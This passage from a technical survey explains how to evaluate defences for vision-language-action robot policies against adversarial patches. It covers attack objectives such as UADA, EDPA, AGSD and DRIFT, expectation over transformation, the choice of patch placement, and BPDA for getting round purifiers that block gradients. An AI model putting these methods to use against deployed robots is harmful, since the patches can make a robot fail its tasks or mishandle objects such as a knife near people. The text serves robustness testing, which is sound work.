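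Their Untargeted Position-aware Attack (UPA) concerns the direction of movement. Let v be the correct change in the gripper's position and v' the change under the patch. The attacker minimises

L_UPA = α · cos(v', v) + β / ‖v' − v‖.

The cosine term turns the gripper away from its intended direction, and the other term penalises a patched movement that stays close to the correct one. Task success was 10.3% with UPA patches made from simulation data and 29.3% with those made from real data. UPA was therefore weaker than plain cross-entropy in both tests, even though it uses more knowledge of the robot's geometry. How well a loss describes the robot's movement is evidently a poor guide to the strength of its patches.

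The Targeted Manipulation Attack (TMA) minimises −Σ log p_t, where t is a bin the attacker has chosen, so the policy becomes more likely to output that action.

### When a wrong action does no harm

Wang and colleagues used TMA to force each of the seven action numbers to zero in turn. With patches made from simulation data, six of the seven attacks reduced the policy's average task success rate to 12.6% or less. When the attack targeted rotation about the x-axis, the policy still succeeded 32.4% of the time on average, and 62.6% on the Object suite. The researchers attribute this to the rotation being redundant in many tasks. An evaluator who had targeted only that rotation would have concluded that the policy was fairly robust.

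The appropriate loss also depends on what counts as harm. *TRAP* (2026) describes a targeted patch for VLAs that produce intermediate reasoning before they act. Printed on something like a tablecloth, the patch steers both the reasoning and the action, so a robot told to hand over an apple might hand over a knife. Even if a defence keeps the success rate at 80% under an untargeted patch, that result doesn't limit how often a targeted patch could make the robot pick up the knife. To measure that risk, an evaluator has to optimise the patch for that outcome and count it separately. An untargeted loss is the natural choice for testing the more modest claim that the robot still completes its tasks.

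### Losses on image features and attention

EDPA stops at the image features. Write z_i for the vector of tile i in the clean image, z'_i for its vector in the patched image, and w_j for the vector of word j in the instruction. With N tiles and M words, the two losses are

L_patch = −(1/N) Σ_i log [ exp(cos(z_i, z'_i)/τ) / Σ_k exp(cos(z_i, z'_k)/τ) ]

L_align = (1/NM) Σ_i Σ_j | cos(z_i, w_j) − cos(z'_i, w_j) |,

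and the attacker maximises 0.8 · L_patch + 0.2 · L_align, after rescaling the two losses to comparable sizes. L_patch measures how hard it is to match each clean tile to its own patched version among all the patched tiles. If all 256 candidates look equally similar, it equals ln 256, or about 5.5. The constant τ controls how sharply the loss separates good matches from poor ones. L_align measures how much the patch changes the similarity between image and instruction. Xu and colleagues varied the weights and found that they hardly mattered for OpenVLA, but for π0 the attack grew stronger as L_patch received more weight.

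Lu and colleagues designed their feature loss, UPA-RFAS, for patches that transfer to policies the attacker has never seen. Its core is ‖z' − z‖₁, the total change in the features, plus a weighted contrastive term like L_patch that compares whole images in a batch. They relate the change in the stand-in model's features to the change g' − g in the target's by

‖g' − g‖₂ ≥ s_min · ‖z' − z‖₂ − e,

where s_min is the smallest singular value of the linear map between the two sets of features and e bounds the change that the map fails to explain. The bound is informative only if s_min isn't close to zero and e is small. Since their fitted map leaves about a third of the variance unexplained, the inequality gives a reason to expect some transfer but guarantees little. It also concerns features only, and a change in features needn't change the action.

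Before each update of the patch, UPA-RFAS also runs an inner loop that adds faint noise to every image, optimised to undo the patch's effect. The outer loop then improves the patch despite this noise. Lu and colleagues intend this to imitate an attack on a robustly trained policy without having to train one. It could suit an attacker who expects the target to have been robustly fine-tuned but has no access to its parameters. One further loss draws the instruction's attention to the patch, and another pulls the patch's features towards chosen phrases and away from the actual instruction.

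*VLA-Hijack* (Wang, Xu and Li, 2026) targets how the policy perceives the robot's body. Its loss is weighted to disrupt mainly the image features of the robot. The attack also injects a false robot body into the policy's perception, and the resulting patches show joints, metallic textures and gripper shapes.

Patches made with UADA, UPA and EDPA also often resemble robot arms, although none of these losses has a term for this. Wang, Xu and Li examined the encoder's features under a UADA patch and concluded that the patch can mislead the policy about the robot's own body. Quite different losses may therefore exploit the same weakness in an undefended policy. This would explain why all three leave OpenVLA with an average success rate below 5%. It would also explain why such results give little guidance on which loss to use once a defence has dealt with that weakness.

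AGSD acts instead on the attention that OpenVLA's action tokens pay to the image tiles. The attacker minimises

L_AGSD = 0.8 · L_attn − 0.2 · L_disp − 0.5 · L_misalign,

where −L_attn is the average attention that the action tokens pay to the tiles under the patch, taken over the last three cross-attention layers. Minimising the loss therefore draws the policy's attention to the patch. The other two terms resemble EDPA's: L_disp grows as the features of the patched image move away from those of the clean one, and L_misalign grows as the match between image and instruction changes.

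The undefended OpenVLA-OFT's average success rate was 2.3% under AGSD and 35.2% under EDPA. For π0, the rates were about 37% and 54%, which would suggest that π0 withstands patches fairly well.

### Flow-matching policies

An evaluator cannot compute cross-entropy, TMA or the original UADA for π0, which has no bins and therefore no p_b. One alternative is to compare the final actions for the patched observation o' and the clean one o, using

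L_action = ‖A(o') − A(o)‖²,

but π0 reaches A through ten denoising steps, and the gradient has to pass back through all of them.

Tae and Lee (2026), in *DRIFT*, attack the direction that the network computes at the very first step:

L_DRIFT = E ‖v(ε, o') − v(ε, o)‖²,

where ε is the noise from which the policy starts. Each update needs one pass through the network instead of ten. An error at this step carries over into all later ones, because the policy computes each new direction from the half-finished action. When Tae and Lee applied the patch at an early step only and used the clean image afterwards, the error shrank at first and then grew about threefold.

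They put a single patch over the gripper in the wrist camera's view and optimised it for 500 updates on images from the Spatial suite alone. The table shows success rates in per cent, averaged over the four suites and converted from the share of clean successes that each patch removed. EDPA's patches measured 64 × 64 pixels on both models. The other attacks used patches of 32 × 32 pixels on π0 and 64 × 64 on its successor, π0.5.

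| Objective | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 95.0 | 97.3 |
| Random noise | 91.6 | 91.0 |
| Final action (UADA adapted to continuous actions) | 82.7 | 67.6 |
| Image features (EDPA) | 71.2 | 95.7 |
| First denoising step (DRIFT) | 0.2 | 0.7 |

In an earlier benchmark, π0 was considerably more robust than policies with action tokens. Tae and Lee call this robustness "largely illusory", because earlier attacks ignored the denoising process. Their results support this for an attacker with full access, whose single patch covering 2% of the wrist image makes π0 fail almost every task.

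It is less clear that the other objectives are inherently weak. Tae and Lee gave every attack the same 500 updates, whereas Xu and colleagues used 50,000 for EDPA. On π0.5, the EDPA patch did less damage than random noise, which suggests that the search failed. The action loss also did badly on the quantity it is designed to maximise, the error in the final action. Its average discrepancy on π0 was 4.3%, compared with 8.5% for DRIFT.

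On π0.5, the strength of the action-loss patches depended heavily on the random start. They removed an average of 34.7% of clean successes on Spatial, with a standard deviation of 46.2 points over three patches. This is close to the largest standard deviation possible with that average, so one patch must have made most or all of the tasks fail and the other two hardly any. An evaluator who kept the strongest patch instead of averaging would have reported a far more damaging attack. DRIFT's advantage on π0.5 may be mainly that it finds a strong patch at every attempt.

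DRIFT also shows that adding terms to a loss can weaken the attack. π0 succeeded 21.6% of the time when the attack targeted the first three steps together and 19.4% when it targeted the first five, compared with 0.2% when it targeted only the first. Tae and Lee attribute this to conflicting gradients: the patch change that most disturbs the first step partly undoes the disturbance at the last step (the cosine between the two gradients is about −0.35). A correction that removes the conflicting parts restored the attack to full strength for three and five steps. When the attack targeted all ten steps, however, the policy kept 85% of its clean successes without the correction and 69% with it, so gradient conflict is probably only part of the explanation. Evaluators therefore have reason to run objectives separately before combining them.

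The success rate collapsed even though the actions changed by only 8.5% of the possible range on average. In the five rollouts that Tae and Lee examined closely, the gripper closed within seven control steps, long before the arm reached the object. In the clean rollouts, it closed at about step 46. A small average error can evidently cause complete failure if it affects the movement the task depends on.

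DRIFT patches transfer poorly. π0.5 kept an 88.8% success rate against a 64 × 64 patch made for π0, and π0 kept 72.0% against one made for π0.5. To test a defended flow-matching policy, an evaluator should therefore optimise the DRIFT loss on the defended policy itself. The SN-TRV tests on π0 did not include such an attack.

### What the defences train against

Adversarial fine-tuning, which trains the encoder to bring the features of patched images closer to those of clean images, updates the patch once for each update of the encoder. It also restarts the patch regularly, so the encoder trains on many patterns, but none has had more than about 1,000 updates, compared with 50,000 for the EDPA attack in the evaluation.

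Before the fine-tuning, UADA, UPA and EDPA were about equally effective. Afterwards, they left average success rates of 21.7%, 38.6% and 34.2% respectively. UADA was the strongest of the three on every suite, although it led EDPA by only 0.2 points on Object. Xu and colleagues do not state whether they re-optimised any of these patches against the fine-tuned encoder. Even so, UADA, which attacks the actions, did better than EDPA, which attacks the features, as one would expect against a defence that trains against a feature loss.

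Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning (SARF), which Zhang and colleagues developed together with AGSD, also changes only the encoder. A frozen teacher policy sees the clean image while a student, whose encoder is in training, sees a disturbed one. Write t_i and s_i for their respective vectors for tile i. Training minimises

L_SARF = 0.5 · L_feat + 1.0 · L_pcad + 0.3 · L_geo.

The first term, L_feat = 1 − (1/N) Σ_i cos(s_i, t_i), keeps the student's features pointing in the same direction as the teacher's.

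The second, L_pcad, compares the teacher's attention with the student's. For each action token, the attention weights over the image tiles form a probability distribution. L_pcad is the average Jensen–Shannon divergence (a measure of difference that is zero for identical distributions) between the teacher's and student's distributions.

The third preserves the relations between tiles:

L_geo = Σ_ij M_ij · (cos(s_i, s_j) − cos(t_i, t_j))² / Σ_ij M_ij,

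apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The weight M_ij is large when the instruction directs the teacher's attention to both tiles, so the loss mainly protects the objects that matter for the task.

Zhang and colleagues re-optimised AGSD patches against the SARF-tuned policy, randomly varying position and angle. Under this attack, the policy's success rates were 83.0% on Spatial, 85.8% on Object, 73.5% on Goal and 43.2% on Long. Without a patch, they were 85.6%, 88.2%, 79.0% and 53.4%, almost the same as the undefended policy's.

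### How far the SARF result goes

With a random-noise patch, the SARF-tuned policy has success rates of 85.0%, 87.6%, 77.8% and 51.2%. The re-optimised attack lowers these by only 1.8 to 8.0 points more. Either SARF has removed nearly all the weaknesses that AGSD can exploit, or the search for a patch went badly. Zhang and colleagues' attention maps show that the SARF-tuned policy's attention stays on the relevant objects under attack. This fits the claim that SARF stabilises attention, but it also means that the attack never achieved its main aim of diverting attention, so the result is little evidence about patches that work in some other way.

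AGSD's objective is nearly the opposite of SARF's. Both give the largest weight to the action tokens' attention, which AGSD draws to the patch and SARF keeps where it was. Their remaining terms act on features, which AGSD disturbs and SARF stabilises. When Zhang and colleagues removed the attention term from SARF, success on Spatial under AGSD fell from 83.0% to 12.5%, not far above the 9.8% of adversarial fine-tuning. SARF's success against AGSD thus depends heavily on protecting the attention that AGSD attacks.

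A patch could plausibly change the actions without drawing that attention. Attention weights determine how much each tile contributes to the action, but what it contributes depends on its features. L_feat averages over all 256 tiles, so if the patch covered 25 of them and reduced the cosine similarity between their features and the teacher's to 0, leaving the rest intact, L_feat would still be only about 0.10. A patch could also influence the instruction tokens, which the action tokens also draw on, and L_pcad does not constrain this route. The attacker does not need to know in advance which of these routes is open, because the gradient of an action loss combines them all.

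The missing test is therefore an attack that re-optimises an action loss against SARF. Zhang and colleagues tried UADA, UPA and EDPA patches on SARF, and average success stayed between 72.6% and 74.0%, but they re-optimised only AGSD. They list adaptive attacks by third parties as future work.

The later SN-TRV study by Zhang and colleagues, which has the same first author as the earlier study, compares EDPA and AGSD against both defences. Its patches are fixed unless marked as adaptive. The table lists its success rates (in per cent) beside the earlier ones.

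| Defence and where the figures come from | Goal, EDPA | Goal, AGSD | Long, EDPA | Long, AGSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial fine-tuning, Xu and colleagues (EDPA) and SARF study (AGSD) | 26.1 | 2.8 | 8.8 | 1.0 |
| Adversarial fine-tuning, SN-TRV study | 60.4 | 2.8 | 27.6 | 1.0 |
| SARF, SARF study (AGSD re-optimised) | 74.6 | 73.5 | 46.0 | 43.2 |
| SARF, SN-TRV study | 74.6 | 73.0 | 46.0 | 43.2 |

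In both studies, adversarial fine-tuning fails almost completely under AGSD. In the SN-TRV study it fails against fixed patches, so changing the attack objective was enough to defeat it. The weakness remains when developers reuse the defence through SN-TRV. Changes taken from adversarial fine-tuning gave the Goal policy 59.2% success under EDPA and 2.0% under AGSD, while changes taken from SARF gave it 72.4% under EDPA and 71.8% under AGSD.

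The figures for adversarial fine-tuning under EDPA differ by 34.3 points on Goal and 18.8 on Long, far more than sampling error would explain. The gap could be explained if Xu and colleagues re-optimised their patches for the fine-tuned encoder, since re-optimisation weakened the same defence by 41.4 points on OpenVLA-OFT's Long suite. The fine-tuned models may also have differed, but this is less likely because the clean success rates match to the decimal, unless someone copied them from the earlier work. Until the discrepancy is resolved, it would be unwise to rely on either set of figures for how well adversarial fine-tuning resists EDPA.

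Agreement between these studies can't count as replication either. The SARF study gives twenty average rates for adversarial fine-tuning, measured without a patch and under noise, UADA, UPA and EDPA. Although the standard deviations differ, all twenty averages are identical to those of Xu and colleagues, which would be very unlikely if the runs were independent.

Re-optimising AGSD patches against SARF did not strengthen the attack. Patches made for the undefended policy left success rates of 73.0% and 43.2%, and the re-optimised patches left 73.5% and 43.2%. With EDPA on OpenVLA-OFT, by contrast, re-optimisation lowered the success rate of every defended version by at least 10.8 points. SARF may leave no better AGSD patch to find, the SN-TRV table may repeat the adaptive figures without marking them, or the optimiser may have stalled. More random starts would help to tell these cases apart.

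### Scoring by the worst objective

An evaluator can organise the tests as a grid, with a row for each objective and a column for each defence. The grid below gives the SARF study's success rates for OpenVLA, in per cent, averaged over the four suites. A defence's score is the lowest value in its column.

| Objective | Undefended | Adversarial fine-tuning | SARF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action error (UADA) | 2.7 | 21.7 | 73.2 (fixed) |
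| Movement direction (UPA) | 2.6 | 38.6 | 74.0 (fixed) |
| Image features (EDPA) | 0.0 | 34.2 | 72.6 (fixed) |
| Attention (AGSD) | 0.0 | 3.4 | 71.4 (re-optimised) |
| **Worst cell** | **0.0** | **3.4** | **71.4** |

Adversarial fine-tuning averages 24.5% across its four cells, but an attacker who can choose the objective will choose AGSD, which reduces the score to 3.4%. Evaluators could also raise an average by adding weak attacks, whereas a new row can only lower a column's minimum or leave it unchanged. If Xu and colleagues had tested only EDPA, the minimum for adversarial fine-tuning would have been 34.2%. Adding UADA lowers it to 21.7%, and adding AGSD lowers it to 3.4%.

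SARF's score of 71.4% is provisional for the same reason. If a re-optimised UADA patch reduced the UADA cell to, hypothetically, 40%, SARF's score would also fall to 40%, even if every other cell stayed higher. SARF would still be well ahead of adversarial fine-tuning, but at 2% it would have no advantage. Filling both defended columns with re-optimised patches would take 40 optimisation runs per suite, with five random starts per cell. An evaluator who can't do them all should begin with the objectives least like the defence's own training loss, which for SARF means UADA.

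## Expectation over transformation

The result in each cell of such a grid also depends on the viewing conditions under which the evaluator made the patch. A patch optimised for one position, angle and lighting level can rely on details that exist only under those conditions. OpenVLA's image tiles are 14 pixels wide, so a shift of seven pixels changes what the tiles under the patch contain. Rotating a 50-pixel patch by 30 degrees moves its corners by about 18 pixels, and resampling it onto the pixel grid blends neighbouring pixels, which removes fine detail. If a lamp brightens the scene by 30%, patch pixels at 0.8 and 0.9 both saturate at 1 and lose the contrast between them.

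When a patch optimised for a single view fails against a defended robot, the failure may have little to do with the defence. The camera may have been a few centimetres from its position during optimisation, or the defence may have resized the image at random and happened to disrupt the pattern. A patch optimised to withstand such small changes might have lost no effectiveness. Re-optimising the patch through the defence doesn't solve this problem if every step uses the same view and the same random choices.

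Expectation over transformation (EOT) makes the patch work on average over many conditions. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues introduced it in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2018), where they 3D-printed a turtle that an image classifier took for a rifle from most angles. The attacker solves

min over δ of E_{t∼T} L(t(x, δ)),

where t is a transformation drawn at random from a distribution T, and t(x, δ) is the camera image x with patch δ inserted under the conditions t. L is a loss that falls as the robot's behaviour gets worse. For a loss that rises instead, such as EDPA's, the attacker maximises the average. In practice the attack also averages over many images x.

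### The sampled gradient

Nobody can average over every possible position and light, so each update draws K transformations, t₁ to t_K, and uses

g = (1/K) Σ_k ∇L(t_k(x, δ)),

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the patch's pixels. On average g equals the true gradient for any K, and its noise shrinks in proportion to 1/√K.

Suppose the gradient for one patch pixel has a mean of 1 (the signal) and a standard deviation of 4 (the noise) over single draws. Averaging K independent draws gives a signal-to-noise ratio of √K/4, which is 0.25 for K = 1, 1 for K = 16 and 2 for K = 64. If the noise is roughly normal and the attack uses only the gradient's sign, as projected gradient descent does, the pixel moves in the right direction 60% of the time with one draw, 84% with 16 and 98% with 64.

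With the computation needed for one update of 64 draws, the attacker could instead make 64 updates with one draw each. These would move the pixel about 13 net steps in the right direction, compared with slightly less than one step for the single update. Many updates with few draws each are therefore usually better early in the search. Near the optimum, the average gradient shrinks relative to the sampling noise, so the patch jitters without improving, and more draws per update or smaller steps begin to help. A published K is hard to judge without the step size and the number of updates.

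### Modelling a printed sheet

The crudest transformations rotate, shift and resize the patch within the image. A camera that views a sheet at an angle also makes its far edge look shorter than its near edge, and none of these operations reproduces that. *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (2026) follows TRAP in modelling perspective, and uses a homography for it. This is a 3 × 3 matrix with entries h₁₁ to h₃₃ that takes a point (u, v) on the sheet to the image point

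x = (h₁₁u + h₁₂v + h₁₃) / (h₃₁u + h₃₂v + h₃₃)

y = (h₂₁u + h₂₂v + h₂₃) / (h₃₁u + h₃₂v + h₃₃).

Printing and photographing a patch also change its colours. The same attack models this change with a third-order polynomial, fitted to a photograph of a printed colour chart taken with the robot's own camera, that predicts how each colour will look in the image. It keeps this mapping fixed during the optimisation and randomises only the brightness and Gaussian noise. This seems a good choice, because an attacker who can measure an effect has no reason to average over it. Making the patch withstand colour shifts that never happen weakens it without any benefit. An attacker without access to the robot's camera has to average over the plausible shifts instead.

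*VLAGuard* (Yin and Zhang, 2026), which develops AGSD and SARF further, adds to the attack loss a penalty that needs no sampling. The penalty sums the absolute differences between neighbouring patch pixels, so it favours smooth patterns, which are less affected by blur and camera noise.

Random scaling changes how much of the image the patch covers. The usual 50-pixel patch covers 5.0% of the image, but this falls to 4.0% at a scale of 0.9 and rises to 6.0% at 1.1. When Lu and colleagues transferred patches from OpenVLA to OpenVLA-OFT, the task success rate was 79.75% with patches covering 3% of the image, 61.5% at 5%, 39.0% at 7% and 20.75% at 10%. On that trend, each additional percentage point of area lowers the success rate by roughly ten points. An evaluator who allows scaling should therefore apply the area limit to the largest size the patch can reach. Lu and colleagues avoid this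 problem by sampling only transformations that preserve area.

### Frames, cameras and tasks

For a classifier, each image can have its own independently drawn transformation. A robot receives a sequence of images. The sheet's position, its colours and usually the light stay the same throughout a rollout, while camera noise differs from frame to frame. The test should therefore draw the fixed conditions once per rollout and the noise once per frame. Suppose a patch makes the policy err badly at half of all angles and has no effect at the others. If the simulator redraws the angle for every frame, the patch disturbs about half the frames of every rollout and could make nearly every rollout fail. A real sheet keeps its angle, so about half the rollouts would be undisturbed.

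In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) simulate the patch as a 25 cm square sheet and compute how it looks from a fixed camera and a wrist camera. They optimise it on FastWAM, a world action model (a robot policy that also learns to predict how the scene will change). At each update, they draw one rotation, brightness and contrast per scene and apply them to both views. Drawing them separately for each camera would partly adapt the patch to combinations that a single sheet can't produce.

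The arm sometimes passes between the camera and the sheet. The usual patch equation pastes the patch over everything, including the arm, which gives the attacker more visible area than a real sheet would have. Liu and colleagues compare depths instead. At each image point inside the sheet's outline, the patch is visible only if

z_patch ≤ z_scene + tolerance,

where z_patch and z_scene are the distances from the camera to the sheet and to whatever the original scene contains there. Elsewhere the original pixels stay.

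The range of sizes must be much wider for a wrist camera than for a fixed one. A sheet's apparent width is inversely proportional to its distance, so its image becomes four times as wide when the camera moves from 60 cm away to 15 cm. A scale range of 0.9 to 1.1 around the initial size would cover only distances from about 55 to 67 cm. Projecting the sheet from the camera's actual position in each frame, as Liu and colleagues do, removes the need to guess this range.

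The patch may also have to work on several tasks. For each update to the patch, Liu and colleagues use one recorded scene from each of the ten tasks in LIBERO's Long suite and weight the tasks equally. Xu and colleagues' results give some idea of how much weaker a patch is on tasks it wasn't made for. They optimised EDPA patches on the Spatial suite and tested them on the other three, where OpenVLA failed every rollout. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 67.8% of the time on Object, 28.2% on Goal and 38.6% on Long, which is 9 to 25 points higher than with patches made for each suite. Xu and colleagues describe the attack as comparable in strength to one made with full access, which is fair for π0 on Goal and Long, where the difference was below two points, but less so for OpenVLA-OFT.

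### Published settings

The table lists what each attack varies while optimising the patch, apart from the scene itself.

| Attack | What varies | Stated ranges |
|---|---|---|
| AGSD, Zhang and colleagues | Rotation, shift, scale, placement, mild perspective and lighting changes | Within 30° either way; up to 10% of the image; 0.9 to 1.1; anywhere in the image |
| VLAGuard's attack, Yin and Zhang | Rotation, shift, scale | Within 30° either way; up to 10% of the image; 0.85 to 1.15 |
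| UPA-RFAS, Lu and colleagues | Position, skew, rotation | Taken from the code of Wang, Han and colleagues |
| *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu and colleagues | In-plane rotation, brightness, contrast | No figures in the main text |
| EDPA, Xu and colleagues | Nothing beyond the images | None |

EDPA's published objective averages over camera images only. The other attacks differ too much in their losses, models and tests for their results to show which ranges work best. AGSD and VLAGuard's attack share most of their loss and differ in the scale range, but the SARF and VLAGuard studies provide no evidence about the effect of widening that range. All 48 average rates in VLAGuard's comparison of attacks are identical to those in the SARF study, which would be very unlikely if Yin and Zhang had rerun the attacks with the wider range.

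In the SARF study, Zhang and colleagues say that they optimised and evaluated all attacks under the EOT ranges in the table. However, their eight EDPA results for OpenVLA-OFT and π0 match those of Xu and colleagues exactly, including the standard deviations. If they copied these results, they compared AGSD and EDPA under different test conditions, which could partly explain AGSD's large advantage on these two policies.

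The number of transformations drawn also varies. Liu and colleagues draw ten per update, one for each task, over 8,000 updates, for a total of 80,000. Lu and colleagues draw a new transformation for each update of the patch and train on two images at a time. Zhang and colleagues do not say how many draws they use.

### Choosing where the patch goes

EOT treats position as a matter of chance, but an attacker who puts down a printed sheet chooses where it goes. What remains random is a small error in placing it, plus any movement of the camera. A better objective separates the two,

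min over δ and c of E_{t∼T(c)} L(t(x, δ)),

where c is the intended position and T(c) covers only the variation around it. Averaging over the whole image, as AGSD does, corresponds to an attacker who drops the sheet without looking. A 50-pixel patch placed uniformly at random also covers any given point near the image centre in about 8% of placements, so some failures will occur simply because the patch hides something. A random-noise patch with the same placements gives the baseline for this.

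Liu and colleagues measured how much the patch's position matters. Using the same patch, they compared placing it beneath the first movable object mentioned in the instruction with placing it at three tabletop positions chosen without regard to the objects. The table below gives average success rates in per cent over the four LIBERO suites, for the version of their patch that uses a root-mean-square distance as its loss. The "best table position" is the one of the three that lowered that policy's success rate the most.

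| Policy | No patch | Random noise beneath the object | Optimised patch, best table position | Optimised patch beneath the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 95.50 | 62.25 | 76.00 | 35.25 |
| LaWAM | 99.00 | 92.25 | 80.25 | 41.75 |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.50 | 86.00 | 76.75 | 41.25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.25 | 87.50 | 75.25 | 49.25 |
| π0 | 93.00 | 76.25 | 50.00 | 24.25 |

Moving the patch from the best table position to beneath the object lowers success by another 26 to 41 points. For FastWAM, even random noise beneath the object lowers success more than the optimised patch does anywhere else on the table. A defence evaluated only with patches in an empty corner of the table could therefore look much stronger than it is against a patch beneath the object.

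Part of the gain may come from the optimisation instead of the object, because Liu and colleagues optimised the patch only at positions beneath objects and not at the table positions. Another test suggests that the exact positions aren't critical. In six tasks with two movable objects, they moved the unchanged patch from beneath the first object to beneath the second, where they had not optimised it for that task. The five policies together succeeded in only 10 of 300 rollouts. In 253 of the 290 failures, the robot still completed its work with the first object, which fits their claim that placement determines which object the robot mishandles. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to optimise patches at the table positions and test them there.

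An evaluator can get some of this information without any new optimisation by grouping the rollouts by patch position. With 500 rollouts and nine image regions, each region has about 55 rollouts, which is enough to identify possible weak spots but not to confirm them without fresh rollouts. *Eva-VLA* (2025) searches, within physical bounds, for the distribution of variations that does the most damage. This makes sense for conditions an attacker controls, such as the position of a sheet. For conditions nobody controls, it gives a more pessimistic figure than the average, and evaluators should label it accordingly.

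### Defences that make random choices

Some defences mask parts of the image at random, add noise or resample the image differently each time. Write r for these choices and f_r for the defended policy when it makes them. The objective becomes

min over δ of E_t E_r L(f_r(t(x, δ))).

The mathematics is the same as for physical variation, but the attacker knows the distribution of r exactly, because it is part of the defence's code. Only the next value is unknown, so each update to the patch needs fresh draws of r. If the attacker uses a fixed seed or a small fixed set of values, the patch overfits to those values and fails against others. The designers' own test of the random-resizing defence for image classifiers had this flaw.

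An attacker gets more attempts against a robot than against a classifier, because the defence redraws r at each decision. Suppose the random choices stop the patch so often that only one decision in ten goes wrong. In a task with 25 decisions, the chance of at least one wrong decision is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or 93%, if the draws are independent. The robot's success rate would then be 7% if a single wrong decision ruins the task, but it could stay high if the robot can recover.

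Other defences run the policy under several random choices and average the resulting actions. The attack has to include the averaging, because the average loss and the loss of the averaged action can be very different. Suppose the correct movement is 0 and the patch makes the policy output +1 under half of the random choices and −1 under the other half. The average squared error is 1, which looks like a success for the attacker, but the averaged action is 0 and the robot moves correctly. Including the averaging takes a lot of compute. If the defence averages ten runs and the attacker draws 64 sets of them, one update takes 640 passes through the policy per image.

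Flow-matching policies draw new noise for each action even without a defence. Liu and colleagues draw new noise for each update but use the same noise for the clean and the patched image, so that any difference between the two outputs comes from the patch. Sharing random values between the two images also helps against a randomised defence, provided that the values change from one update to the next.

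To test whether a defence depends on its randomness, the evaluator can freeze r, give the attacker its value and re-optimise the patch. If the defence fails with r frozen but works with r random, it depends on the randomness. The next step is then to increase the number of draws used to optimise the patch until the robot's success rate stops falling. If that rate levels off well above the rate with r frozen, the randomness may provide real protection within the attacker's limits.

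### When the averaging goes wrong

If the ranges are too narrow, the patch loses its effect as soon as the conditions leave them. To detect this, the evaluator can vary one condition at a time beyond its range, for example by turning the patch from 0 to 60 degrees in steps of ten, and plot the robot's success rate. A sharp rise just past the edge of the range shows that the patch is overfitted to it. The evaluator can also measure the patch's size, angle and brightness in recorded frames from the test, since any values outside the ranges show that the ranges don't cover the test.

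Wide ranges can also weaken the patch, because one pattern has to serve every condition. For any particular condition, the best shared patch can't be stronger than the best patch made for that condition alone. There is little direct evidence of how much strength is lost against robot policies. The closest is a test by Lu and colleagues, who varied the limit on the faint noise that UPA-RFAS adds to images while optimising the patch. As they raised the limit from 1/255 to 4/255, the target policy's success rate fell from 62.75% to 58.0%, but at 16/255 it was back up to 61.5%. They take this to mean that moderate noise works best. With 400 rollouts per setting, though, the standard error of the largest difference is about 3.5 points, so the pattern could be chance. The test is also only indirect evidence about EOT, because this noise is optimised to oppose the patch, whereas EOT's transformations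 are random.

To measure how much effectiveness a patch loses by covering a range of conditions, the evaluator can make a second patch for one condition in the middle of the range and test both patches there. If the specialised patch leaves the policy with a much lower success rate, the shared patch is much weaker because it also has to cover the rest of the range. The evaluator then has to decide whether a real attacker would face so much uncertainty. An attacker who can look at the workbench first could bring several patches, each made for a different part of the range, and use the most suitable one.

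With too few draws, noise in the gradient makes the attack's updates inconsistent. To check for this, the evaluator can compute the gradient twice for the same patch, using two independent sets of K draws, and take the cosine similarity of the results. In the worked example, if every pixel has the same signal and noise, the expected similarity is K/(K + 16), which is 0.06 for one draw, 0.5 for 16 and 0.8 for 64. Low similarity is tolerable early on, when the updates are small and numerous. If it stays low and the success rate has stopped falling, the evaluator should double K and continue. If the success rate then falls again, the earlier plateau was due to gradient noise rather than the defence's limit.

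The last failure is to optimise the patch under one set of ranges and test it under another. Lu and colleagues sample positions and angles during the optimisation but test at one predetermined site per suite. Liu and colleagues switch off the random rotation, brightness and contrast for the test. Yin and Zhang's physical tests, by contrast, include light 30% dimmer than normal, although the ranges they list for the optimisation do not include lighting. Both kinds of mismatch tend to make a defence look stronger than it is, because the patch is either weaker from being optimised for conditions that never occur in the test or tested in conditions it wasn't optimised for.

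The images used to make the patch can be mismatched too. Lu and colleagues cut OpenVLA-OFT's success rate to 5.75% with a patch made from simulated images. With a patch made from recordings of real robots, the same policy succeeded 40.25% of the time. The stand-in model also differed between the two cases, so the images may explain only part of the gap.

An evaluator can check for a mismatch by making one patch under each set of ranges and testing both patches under both sets. Under each set, the policy's success rate should be lower with the patch made for that set, apart from sampling error. If it clearly isn't, either the search for that patch failed or its loss is a poor guide to task success. The evaluator should then repair the attack before drawing any conclusion about the defence.

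## Testing defences that clean the image or raise an alarm

Adapting an attack is hardest when the defence blocks the gradient. After robust fine-tuning, an attacker can still compute a gradient from the action back to the patch. Purifiers and detectors usually prevent this because they make discrete decisions, such as whether a region is suspicious, which treatment to apply, or whether to raise an alarm. A gradient search can stall at any of these decisions even when there is a patch that defeats the defence.

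### Where the gradient stops

Suppose a purifier gives a region of the image a suspicion score q and repaints the region if q exceeds a threshold τ. Let B equal 1 on the pixels it repaints and 0 elsewhere, and let u be the replacement content. The policy then receives

x̂ = (1 − B)·x' + B·u

instead of the patched image x'.

If the patch scores 0.9 and the threshold is 0.5, a small change that lowers the score to 0.88 does not change B. The loss stays the same, so the gradient through the threshold is zero, even though a patch that scored 0.49 would reach the policy untouched.

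Repainting blocks the gradient in another way. If B covers the whole patch and u comes only from the surrounding pixels, x̂ contains nothing of the patch, so a slight change to the patch's colours has no effect downstream. A purifier that picks the most suspicious of several regions adds another obstacle, because the gradient is calculated with that choice fixed and doesn't show what would happen if it switched.

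These are obfuscated gradients, as in the broken image classifiers. The optimiser returns roughly the patch it started from, so the defended policy's success against that patch is not evidence of robustness.

### Borrowing a gradient for the backward pass

Athalye and colleagues designed backward-pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) for defences of this kind. It works as follows for a patch and a purifier g.

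1. Paste the patch into the camera image and run the real purifier, with its real thresholds and repainting, to get x̂ = g(x').
2. Run the policy on x̂ and compute the attack loss.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to x̂, which is possible because the policy itself is differentiable.
4. Carry this gradient back from x̂ to x' using the derivative of a smooth function h that resembles g.
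5. Update the patch and return to the first step.

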